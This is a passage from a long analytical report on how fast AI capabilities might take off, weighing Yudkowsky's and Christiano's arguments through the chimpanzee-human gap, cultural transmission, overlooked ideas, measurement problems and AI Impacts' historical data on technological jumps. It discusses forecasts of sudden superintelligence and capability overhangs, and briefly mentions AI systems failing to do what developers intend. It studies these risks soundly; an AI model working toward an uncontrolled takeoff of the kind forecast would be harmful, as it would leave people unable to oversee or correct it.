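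Natural selection also can't have added very many genes since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a brain suited to a chimpanzee's life can make it capable in a huge number of domains at once.

Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for civilisation. Yudkowsky accepts that progress in generality should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it, but he thinks the small change exists whatever anyone is optimising. For AI to transform the economy gradually, developers would have to find less general methods first, and these would have to spread widely before anyone found the more general one. He sees no reason to treat this as the default.

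The argument doesn't require humans to have a radically new kind of brain. Cotra suggested to Yudkowsky that if our brains are mostly just bigger, AI might also become general through slow, steady work on existing methods. He replied that the Wright brothers' plane didn't need a new kind of steel to be the first to fly. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the same online supplement, he and Soares say that human brains are three or four times larger than those of other primates and only slightly upgraded. They note that we have no special engineering module to explain why we reached the Moon and chimpanzees didn't. So Yudkowsky and Christiano could agree that brain size explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees and still disagree about what that implies.

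Even if humans did cross a threshold, there may not be another one for AI to cross. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is in an important sense a step from zero to one, which cannot happen again. Language models start out with human language and a great deal of human science, so acquiring these can't transform them as it transformed our ancestors. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, but they suspect there are others.

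### Whether selection could have made culture gradual

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gives about a 50% chance that a simple change would have made chimpanzees, or some other animal, much better at accumulating culture. He also gives a combined credence of roughly 55% to two explanations, other than Christiano's, for why animals lack advanced culture, namely that it was of little use to less able animals or too complex for them. Under either of these, AI could improve abruptly, as Yudkowsky expects, even if developers were aiming at the right ability all along.

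Complexity is the hardest of these explanations to judge. Parrots can form words easily but have nothing like a simple language, while human infants have a sophisticated ability to learn language. If this ability depends on other mental skills that took a long time to evolve, chimpanzees may have been many evolutionary steps away from it. An AI that already had those other skills could then acquire language quickly. But the grammar of human language may just reflect ways of thinking that our ancestors already had, in which case they needed little more to develop language.

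Ngo gives two reasons why culture might be of little use until a species is nearly human. It may pay off only in large groups, and the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's work suggests that our brains grew because our ancestors had to manage larger ones. It may also need very accurate copying, as Lewis and Laland's experiments suggest. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the expected length of a chain of learners, counting the one who fails, is

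expected length = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

Every halving of the error rate therefore doubles the length of the chain.

Other experiments connect culture with accurate copying. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews studies in which chains of volunteers made paper aeroplanes, baskets or hand-axes, each learning from the people before them. The products were more likely to improve along the chain when people could teach or talk, and when groups were larger. According to *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, chimpanzees pass on simple techniques, but humans keep improving theirs, and accurate copying of complex skills seems rare in other species.

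However, the formula has no threshold. If a species halved its error rate every hundred thousand years, its chains would double in length just as often, which is steady exponential growth. Lewis and Laland's result makes a rapid rise easier to believe, but it is not enough to support a sudden one.

### Pope's reply about wasted learning

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. An animal learns throughout its life but passes on only its genes, so everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one.

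Nearly all of this learning was lost until humans began to pass some of it on. Pope estimates that even if each generation handed down only one part in 10,000 of what it learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Individual brains could have been improving quite smoothly throughout. The jump came when culture made use of an overhang, a stock of unused resources that a new development can suddenly put to use.

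For AI to jump in this way, developers would have to train a huge number of systems from scratch, let each learn for billions of steps, then delete them all and keep only a slight adjustment to how the next ones start out. Nobody does this, because it would waste nearly all of the computing power. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep what the model learns. Pope mentions one experimental method that spent 10 to 40 times as much computing power on learning within each round as on the adjustment between rounds. Later researchers removed almost all of the learning within rounds and got about the same performance.

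Pope thinks AI that does AI research, or that seeks out its own training data, could speed progress up a great deal, so he isn't predicting a slow takeoff. He expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and he thinks we can't infer from human evolution how abrupt it would be.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, proposes a different order of events. Our ancestors may already have been passing on about as much as was worth passing on. Then some other change made it more valuable to learn from others, and humans evolved to pass on more. That change might have been culture starting to spread and evolve from brain to brain, which happens once each piece of culture produces more than one copy of itself on average.

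This would be a threshold like the one in a nuclear pile. A small, smooth improvement in copying accuracy could determine whether a skill dies out or spreads to everybody. As an invented example, suppose that each person who knows a skill shows it to 1.1 learners on average. At 90% accuracy, each expert leaves behind 0.99 new experts, and after a hundred generations only 37% of the original number remain. At 95% accuracy, each expert leaves behind 1.045, and after a hundred generations there are about 82 times the original number.

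*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a simulation study, found a threshold of this kind. When most individuals in the model started out learning from each other, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. The threshold rose to nearly 100% when most started out learning alone, which is more realistic. The model's assumptions were deliberately unfavourable to social learning, so the real threshold may be lower.

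Christiano can use this result too. Models of this type often contain a "fitness valley", in which relying a little on other animals' knowledge leaves an individual worse off, even though relying on it a lot would make it much better off. Evolution is unlikely to cross such a valley because each step has to be beneficial on its own. A developer who foresees the eventual benefit may be willing to lose money for a few years, and so might reach the valuable ability earlier and in a weaker form.

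Pope's comparison also considers only what AI systems learn in training. A language model can learn a lot about a problem while working on it, but by default it loses this when the task ends. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory and the lack of continuous learning may be holding AI back, and that something could "click" once developers fix them. If so, AI may have an overhang of its own, though probably a much smaller one, because copies of a model already share everything they learned in training, whereas every chimpanzee has to start again.

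### What would make the chimpanzee case count

To argue for a sudden takeoff from the difference between chimpanzees and humans, Yudkowsky has to show that a small change once had large effects, and that AI developers will find a similar change late, when they have enough computing power to exploit it at once and before weaker versions have come into wide use. Christiano expects them to find it early, in a system too weak to do much with it. Yudkowsky called this very plausible, but argued that somebody could then give the system a hundred times more computing power, and that it might also have skills early humans lacked, such as writing code. He sees no reason why going from an exciting result to a dangerous one should take five years.

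Christiano's argument works only if evolution would have produced civilisation gradually had it been selecting for culture. Showing that evolution was selecting for something else isn't enough, because progress might still have been sudden if it had selected for culture. Pope's argument requires that most of the human jump came from putting previously wasted learning to use, and that AI has no comparable store of wasted learning.

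None of them has shown this. The evidence on copying suggests that culture did have a threshold, which supports Yudkowsky's argument. But the threshold was in what a population could pass on, so it is a poor guide to what will happen when a single system becomes a little more intelligent, especially if the system has already read most of what humanity has written.

In 2021, Yudkowsky said that nobody had yet seen a system that generalised more widely than the neural networks of the time but less widely than humans. Today's language models, which write software and complete longer and longer tasks, look a lot like such a system. He had allowed that such systems might exist for a few years before the end, so they don't refute him, but Christiano's view predicted them more clearly.

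Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the length of task AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially for several years. This does little to reassure them, because nobody knows what carried humans over the threshold or how far AI is from a similar one. They say crossing it might take a model three or four times larger, or a new design and another decade of research. By their own figures, which rely on an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, models grew about a thousandfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4 without a takeoff. Size alone is therefore less likely to be what triggers a takeoff than the comparison with chimpanzee brains suggests. They now call a very fast takeoff "decently likely" and say that their case against building superintelligence doesn't depend on it.

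## The argument that developers will optimise the wrong things

Despite their disagreements, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect people to build general intelligence deliberately. Christiano thinks developers will anticipate it and invest heavily. Yudkowsky thinks it is easier to build on purpose than by accident, so he never expected it to be a side effect of other work.

But wanting to build general intelligence doesn't give developers a way to train for it. Even if technology improves steadily in whatever people optimise, AI developers may not be optimising the abilities that drive takeoff. If they are neglecting an ability that would be easy to add, it could appear as suddenly as teaching did at the driving schools. If they can't tell whether an ability is getting better, it could improve slowly, if at all. A driving school would have the same problem training instructors if nobody in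 the city could tell a good lesson from a bad one, because it wouldn't know whether its course worked.

### Ideas that a whole field overlooks

Ngo argues for a sudden takeoff in the second half of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He says that even if evolution missed something simple and important, AI researchers may do the same. He gives only about a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

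His example is neural networks. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple networks. The field of AI went on to dismiss neural networks altogether, though nearly all of today's AI is based on them.

Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen an animal learn from its culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from culture. AI researchers can at least look at humans to see which abilities to aim for, but they have made little progress in understanding how human intelligence works.

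Developers also don't understand the details of what they build. An engineer who designs a jet engine chooses the shape of each blade, but AI researchers choose a general design and a training method, and the training then sets billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Ngo thinks this makes researchers more likely to miss an important idea, because their hunches have little connection to what makes a network work.

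Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee example depends on evolution having missed a simple change and on developers not missing the simple changes available to them. Ngo gives these probabilities of 50% and 30%, which would mean a 15% chance of both if they were independent. He still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the arguments are speculative and leave out most of what matters. His question about developers also sets a very high bar. A field could fail the test by overlooking one good idea for five years, even if nobody noticed a jump when the idea arrived.

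Researchers usually test ideas on small models because large ones are expensive, so they can easily miss good ideas that fail at small scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained language models of two small sizes with several well-known techniques. The techniques they expected to help mainly at large scale made the smaller models worse and made little overall difference to the larger ones.

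Leo Gao, in *Takes on takeoff*, points out that one of the many ideas that have failed so far may suddenly start working once developers have far more computing power, and that it is very hard to tell beforehand which one. Because lots of people would have tried it independently, competition might stop one group from getting far ahead, but capabilities across the frontier could still jump.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and Doom 1*, thinks something like this is happening now. He expects superintelligence to come from a learning method closer to the brain's, rather than from large language models (LLMs), which get most of the attention. He thinks the new method will look irrelevant until it can do something impressive that LLMs can't. By then, he guesses, it will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence, and that work will take at most two years. He also expects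 the method to need so little computing power that one gaming graphics card could train it. The world's existing chips could then run hundreds of millions of copies, which would be an enormous overhang.

Byrnes concedes that it is rare for a very profitable technology to be feasible for years and then arrive in a sudden breakthrough. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheeled suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase example shows that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but it doesn't show that finding such an idea has large effects on the world.

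A commenter on Byrnes's essay replies, much as Christiano would, that a weaker version of the new method will come first. Developers could combine it with LLMs and run it on huge clusters of chips while it was still inefficient. The commenter expects someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence. Byrnes answers that something would have to hold the new method back after its first impressive results, and he can't see what. The commenter replies that inefficiency would. An early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while. One could explain the core of an LLM in about thirty pages, but getting from there to today's models took many years of research.

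### Whether insight and computing power multiply each other

When a field overlooks an idea, the effect depends partly on how much computing power builds up in the meantime. Ngo asks whether insight and computing power are substitutes or complements. More computing power makes an insight matter less if they are substitutes and more if they are complements.

Suppose a system produces one unit of output for each unit of computing power, until somebody has an insight that either adds 5 units of output or doubles the total.

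| Computing power | Output before | Output if the insight adds 5 | Output if the insight doubles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 105 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 2,000 |

The insight that adds 5 units of output is a big improvement at 10 units of computing power, but hardly noticeable at 1,000. The insight that doubles output adds 10 units at the smaller scale and 1,000 at the larger. If computing power grows about fourfold a year, going from 10 units to 1,000 takes a little over three years. If developers overlook the second insight for that long, its effect when they find it will be a hundred times larger.

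Ngo's best guess is that computing power and new ideas used to be substitutes, because AI programs relied on hand-written knowledge about particular subjects. He thinks they are now more likely to be complements, since most new ideas are ways to make better use of computing power. He therefore doubts that other technologies are a good guide to how often AI progress will jump. Better comparisons would be fields that depend directly on something that keeps getting exponentially cheaper, such as DNA sequencing.

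The best evidence on this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They trained small models of two kinds, the transformer, which is the 2017 design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design. They then measured how much more computing power the LSTM needed to reach the same error. It needed 7.9 times as much for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extrapolating to larger models, they estimate that the LSTM would need about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017. At the scale of 2023, they estimate it would need 352 times as much as even an early form of the transformer.

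The ratio's growth matters because a fixed ratio would equal the same number of years of progress at any scale. Doubling output adds far more output at a larger scale, but doubling it by adding chips always takes the same time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a doubling takes about six months, so a ratio of 77 equals 3.1 years and a ratio of 352 equals 4.2. Discovering the transformer in 2023 would therefore have been a bigger jump than discovering it in 2017, but only by about a year, and still well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

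These results also bear on an older exchange in which Christiano wrote that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights, and Yudkowsky offered the transformer as a counterexample. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they can explain (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Most of the other techniques they tested each cut the computing power needed by less than half. They conclude that algorithmic progress has come in rarer and larger steps than smooth trends suggest.

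This supports Yudkowsky on algorithms. But by an earlier estimate that they cite, the computing power used in training grew about ten-million-fold in a decade, compared with a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms. The steady growth in computing power may have hidden a good deal of unevenness in algorithmic progress.

The larger ratios are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they depend heavily on how well the LSTMs were tuned. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data and everything after 2023. Even so, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that current estimates of how much algorithmic improvements raise capabilities assume that the benefit doesn't depend on scale.

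### Training on whatever is easy to measure

Developers may know exactly which ability they want and still be unable to train for it. They may find it hard to give good feedback, build the right training environment, or get several AIs to interact in the right way. When training produces abilities other than the ones developers wanted, Ngo calls the result capabilities misspecification.

Developers might then train on the most measurable tasks that seem to require intelligence and hope that the skills carry over. GPT-3, for example, picked up other abilities while learning to predict text. If the ability to do research also arrived as a by-product, the fact that developers had wanted it all along would do little to make it arrive gradually.

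Ngo accepts Christiano's point that this has so far happened only within single training runs. He replies that AI systems' failures to do what people intend have also been isolated, yet many researchers expect them to get worse as systems generalise in ways nobody understands well. The comparison shows that a good record so far isn't enough to dismiss the worry, but it gives little reason to expect a jump, because the claim that those failures will get worse is also a forecast.

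### Why neglected abilities might improve slowly

The same mismatch between what developers want and what they can train for could slow takeoff down. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that fully automating AI research wouldn't quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

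Reed thinks AI systems become good at the tasks they practise, rather than drawing on a single general intelligence that grows over time. This would explain why their abilities are so uneven. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, he says, and still be far from able to practise law. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed doubts that anyone will reach superintelligence by fixing failures one by one at that pace.

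For most work, the data a model would need for practice don't exist. The internet is full of advice about running companies and negotiating, but it contains few records of people doing these things step by step. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Software is the main exception, because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, matching today's progress in AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other jobs are now where coding would have been without the internet.

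A common reply is that better algorithms will learn from much less data. An algorithm that learns a thousand times as much from each record could do as well with 100 useful records as today's methods do with 100,000, but it would have no advantage in a field with no useful records.

Simulated practice won't fill the gap either, according to Reed, because automated researchers can't grade work they don't yet understand. Suppose one designs a training method to make the next model better at winning elections. It can check the model's score on an election test, but only voters can show whether the test measures the right thing. Even in software, Reed notes, the programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on a popular benchmark.

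Markets are a further problem because much of the information doesn't exist until people make choices. A company can't collect customers' reactions to a product before they have seen it, and Reed suspects that no simulator, however intelligent, could predict them. He therefore expects AI to improve field by field, as companies deploy it and persuade customers to share what they learn. A developer could instead build its own factories and record its workers, but this would also be slow and expensive.

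Reed's conclusion depends on how broad a range of abilities takeoff requires. He accepts that coding and AI research can improve much faster than other abilities, because success there is easier to score and AI companies are their own customers. If progress in AI research is enough to change the course of takeoff, developers are already optimising the ability that matters most, and Reed's argument is mainly about how long other abilities will take to catch up.

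Byrnes disagrees with him about what intelligence is. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence needn't already know a subject, because it can work it out. People with similar brains learn thousands of different jobs, and he expects one AI design to do the same, but far faster. Reed replies that isolated researchers couldn't tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

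This seems the weakest step in Reed's argument. Developers could leave all of chemistry or contract law out of a model's training, then measure how quickly it learned the missing subject. An algorithm that did well on many such tests might also learn quickly in a factory. It would still have to be used there and make some mistakes, but perhaps for weeks rather than years.

### How much of this the gradual view can absorb

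Shah replies to Ngo that people select AI systems for intelligence, whereas evolution didn't select for it. He would find a jump much more believable if Ngo could show that people don't do this either. This is a good answer to the claim that developers want the wrong thing. It is less convincing against capabilities misspecification, where developers want the right thing but have to train on something else. Shah could reply that developers also choose which models to keep, fund and copy, and that these choices favour intelligence even when each training run has a cruder target. This works only if developers can recognise intelligence, and Reed doubts that they can in most fields.

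Another reply is Ngo's own point that people can fill gaps in an AI's abilities. When they do, the AI's usefulness may rise smoothly even if the field has overlooked something big. They also leave records of the missing steps, which are the kind of data Reed says AI companies lack.

This smoothing depends on the gaps closing a few at a time. Suppose AI does its share of a project instantly, so only the human share takes time. If the human share falls from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, the same team can complete 5, 10 and then 20 times as many projects as it could without AI. But if one overlooked idea cuts the share from 5% to 0.1%, the multiple jumps from 20 to 1,000. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a gradual handover, because in its economic model each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do by a fixed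 percentage. Ngo's argument is a reason to question that assumption.

### Observations that would separate the two predictions

The clearest test would come from fields where AI companies have no customers and little data, such as factory management. Suppose AI research speeds up greatly and models soon improve at factory management, diplomacy and surgery all at once, before anyone has deployed them there. That would show Reed was wrong and make Byrnes's idea of a general ability to work things out much more plausible. If each field improves only after companies have spent a year or two working in it, Reed's prediction would hold.

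An easier test is to give each new generation of models an unfamiliar kind of task and count the attempts it needs to become competent. If that number fell steeply, it would weaken the argument from missing data, even if most industries hadn't changed yet.

The sudden version can be tested by watching how much single ideas contribute and whether their benefits grow with scale. Another design with an advantage as large as the transformer's would support Ngo, particularly if researchers had known about the idea for years and dismissed it. If a small team took such a design from its first impressive result to overtaking everything else in a few months, that would fit Byrnes's estimate, while several years of work by thousands of people would fit Christiano's view.

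Slow and uneven progress today is only weak evidence against a later jump. Byrnes expects LLMs to keep falling short until a different method replaces them, so he and Reed predict much the same thing before that happens.

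## Whether past technological jumps came in quantities few people optimised

Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee example implies that if progress is smooth in whatever many people are trying to improve, most big jumps in past technologies should have come in quantities that few people were working on. AI Impacts' investigation of past technologies is the obvious place to check this, although its researchers didn't set out to test it, and Grace lists it among the questions they left open.

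### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in a sudden jump. It asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. It then looked for data on related quantities, excluding those nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. It has not finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

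This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas. They reassessed each trend as new records arrived, but changed the expected rate of progress only after two surprising records in a row.

The study found 63 events that put at least one trend more than ten years ahead. Ten were robust jumps of more than a century, and five were robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 departed from trends too noisy or sparse for the departure to mean much. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large robust jump.

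AI Impacts treats its figures, including the 32%, as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are, because people may be more likely to suggest technologies that jumped. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 technologies have jumped. If people suggest 12 of those 20, along with 26 that turn out to be smooth, researchers will find jumps in 32% of the cases they study, although the true rate is 2%. Even so, Grace came away thinking that jumps were more common than she had expected, partly because the team found some where it hadn't been looking.

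Nuño Sempere tried to get closer to the true base rate of big jumps. He took 50 technologies that he expected to be a roughly random selection and judged which had probably made one. He identified at least seven (14%): aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets and aluminium production. His method reduces the selection problem but relies heavily on his judgement. He counted printing, for example, but AI Impacts found no robust jump from the printing press, only that book production began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104.

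These figures are the chances that a technology jumps at some point in its history. AI Impacts also gives a rate of about one large robust jump per thousand years of each trend. At that rate, a single trend would have about a 2% chance of such a jump during a 20-year takeoff.

### The ten largest jumps

AI Impacts didn't record how many people were trying to improve each quantity, so the last column below is this report's judgement, based mainly on Grace's descriptions. Several entries are debatable.

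| Event | What jumped | Main cause | Were many people trying to improve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Egypt began building colossal stone pyramids | Probably few |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | One engineer's ambition | Few wanted size for its own sake |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Cable replaced ships | Many wanted speed, few worked on cables |
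| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | A new cable, after the first had failed | Many wanted speed, few worked on cables |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | Germany wanted to shell Paris from 75 miles away | No, altitude was a by-product |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Planes could finally fly far enough | Yes |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | A new theory allowed a much thinner deck | Unclear |
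| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | A new source of energy | To some extent |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | Rockets could finally fly far enough | Yes |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | A new class of materials | Yes |

The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun fit Christiano's claim best. As far as Grace can tell, the *Great Eastern* was built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired a small shell 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building.

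The pyramids are probably another example of a jump in a quantity few people optimised. The height of the tallest structures took 7,000 years to rise from 5 metres to 13, and then Djoser's pyramid reached 62.5. Within about a century the record was 146.5 metres, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The AI Impacts blog essay *observed patterns around major technological advancements* attributes many building and ship records mainly to someone having the means and the desire to build something large.

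Other jumps came in quantities that people were competing over. Shipping companies had a title for the fastest passenger liner, and in 1919 several teams were competing for a newspaper's cash prize for the first non-stop flight. Both superpowers were working hard on missiles in the 1950s. Physicists had been raising the record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, since discovering the first one in 1911.

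The superconductor case fits Christiano's view poorly. Many people were working on the problem, but most were studying metal alloys, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, two researchers who had abandoned alloys found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that limit. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the following year, which put the record 140 years ahead of its trend. Yudkowsky expects something similar in AI, with a whole field pursuing a goal while almost nobody tries the approach that works.

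The transatlantic telegraph is similar. Many people wanted news to cross the ocean faster, but one businessman, Cyrus Field, seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable. After the first working cable failed within about a month, he struggled for years to raise money for another.

Christiano could reply that some of these jumps had little practical use at first. *Observed patterns* describes the first version of a new capability as almost always terrible. The plane that crossed the Atlantic in 1919 was a bomber whose builders had sacrificed other useful features for range, so the flight probably did little to make ordinary travel cheaper or safer. This reply is less convincing for missiles, which cut the minimum time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

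### Features and purposes

AI Impacts came closer to testing Christiano's claim when it sorted its trends by how near each was to the point of the activity. A feature is something good that isn't the main purpose, such as a ship's size. A performance measure roughly captures the purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. These are the results, counting jumps of more than ten years whether or not they were robust:

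| Kind of trend | Number of trends | Jumps per trend | Jumps over 100 years per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Product features jumped about fourteen times as often as product performance. This is the best historical support for the idea that progress is smoother in the quantities people are trying to improve.

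However, there are only six performance trends. Roughly half or more of the jumps in product features came from the sizes of ships and structures, and the jumps in warship size disappear if one expects hyperbolic growth. People don't necessarily neglect features, either. They competed fiercely over the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but AI Impacts must have put it in another category, because it had a large jump and none of the performance trends did.

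AI Impacts also gives a theoretical reason to expect value to improve more smoothly than technical features. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will pursue that speed even if the gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to make. When they succeed, bullet speed may jump, but buyers get only a little more for their money. The argument holds only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance.

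### Nuclear weapons

Christiano told Yudkowsky that he expects AI to develop like aeroplanes, computers or solar panels, and that Yudkowsky seems to expect it to develop like nuclear weapons. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what is plausible for AI.

In the thousand or so years before nuclear weapons, explosives became roughly four times as powerful by weight, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons added eleven more doublings. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and more than 3,000 years under other reasonable assumptions about the trend.

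Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power mainly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. The chain reaction explains very little of the jump, since older explosives used chain reactions too. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, even the worst possible first nuclear weapon would have been far more explosive than any chemical one. AI Impacts sees no obvious counterpart to this energy gap in AI.

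The jump may disappear if one measures cost. These are rough estimates in 2014 dollars of the cost of explosive power equal to one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more early nuclear bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs including development, 1946 | $111,000 |

At first, nuclear weapons weren't clearly a cheaper way to blow things up than conventional bombs. The comparison understates the cost of conventional bombs, because their figures cover only the explosive material. AI Impacts also lacks a price record long enough to measure a jump.

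Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considers two reasons why cost might change smoothly. The first is that people start a project as soon as it is worthwhile, so nothing suddenly becomes a bargain. This doesn't fit the history of the bomb. A few years before it was built, even physicists generally thought it impossible, and once governments took the idea seriously they considered it worth a significant share of national output. The second is that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are plenty of small ones to find. Grace thinks the bomb gives this some support.

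But armies also care about the cost of delivering explosives. With a nuclear bomb, one plane could do the work of a large fleet, and Grace points out that planes and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen abruptly even if the cost of the explosive didn't.

The bomb was also unusual in being a practical weapon from the start. The first laser had at least as big a physical advantage over earlier light sources, yet it wasn't very useful. *Observed patterns* attributes the difference to how expensive it was to try again. Laser builders could cheaply make a poor version and improve it. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had to work quickly and secretly with extremely scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before testing anything. By this reasoning, AI is more likely to arrive in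 a powerful form if each attempt is very expensive and developers keep their early versions to themselves.

### AlphaGo

Yudkowsky says AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go, while Christiano says a large laboratory had entered a field that had received very little investment. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* partly supports Christiano. A few amateurs wrote the earliest programs, but from about 1990 more and more programmers worked on them full time, often in teams. Large corporations became openly involved only around 2016. Computing power also rose sharply, from laptops with two-core processors at an event in November 2014 to 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips for AlphaGo's match in October 2015.

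Go players measure strength in ranks, each worth about one handicap stone. In 2012, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, the program Zen beat a professional of the highest rank after receiving a five-stone handicap. Under computer-go.info's conventions, the professional is 9 dan and the handicap is worth 4½ ranks, so the win suggests Zen played at about 4½ dan. Christiano puts the earlier rate of progress at about one stone a year. At that rate, programs would have reached 9 dan in 2016 or 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017. If Zen's win is a fair guide, programs reached the top human level at about the time the earlier rate implied.

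They then went far beyond it. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reports that a new version in October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. Christiano estimated that the best system was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012 on the Elo scale, which predicts how often one player will beat another. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year:

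3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress in about 5 years, or 11 years ahead

Christiano first suggested that AlphaGo's successor was five or six years ahead. After allowing for better hardware and for ratings that exaggerate the gaps between strong programs, he settled on about ten years, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity.

Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen handicap stones as the measure of Go progress in hindsight because they made it look predictable, but Christiano's graph dated from 2014. Ratings from games between programs don't settle whether progress was sudden. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) shows slow progress up to 2012 and a big jump on the full-sized board in 2016, but the crucial years are missing because the server that produced the ratings was down from 2012 to 2015.

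Many more people had worked on chess than on Go, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best program's rating equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The largest departure from the trend it mentions is about four years. This contrast with Go fits Christiano's claim. But the chess ratings come from games on standard hardware, so they leave out gains from using much more hardware, which was one of the main reasons for AlphaGo's jump.

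### Choosing the measure afterwards

Yudkowsky says that people who like smooth graphs can always find some. He says even the atomic bomb could be made to look like part of a smooth trend by measuring destruction against the whole arms industry's spending. A commenter on *observed patterns* adds that if one can choose any measure and any period, every technology will be smooth by some measure. Even an AI that improved itself to superintelligence overnight would count as smooth, because each version would be only modestly better than the last.

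The choice of what to measure can also favour jumps. AI Impacts found that the speed of sending a short transatlantic message jumped by more than 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate, while the amount of information cables could carry grew smoothly. A jump in any strategically important ability could disrupt a gradual takeoff. GPT-3 may have been on trend at predicting text but ahead of trend at writing code. If ten such abilities each had an independent 2% chance of a large jump, the chance of at least one would be about 18%.

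A critic of Sempere's exercise asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. European shipbuilders might have seen a steady trend, but that would not have helped the Aztecs, who had never seen the ships. People who need to act get warning from a steady trend only if they are watching it and know what it implies.

These objections are weaker against a measure chosen in advance, such as world output in Christiano's doubling test. Yudkowsky, however, thinks world output would miss most of what matters.

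### Whether AI resembles the technologies in the sample

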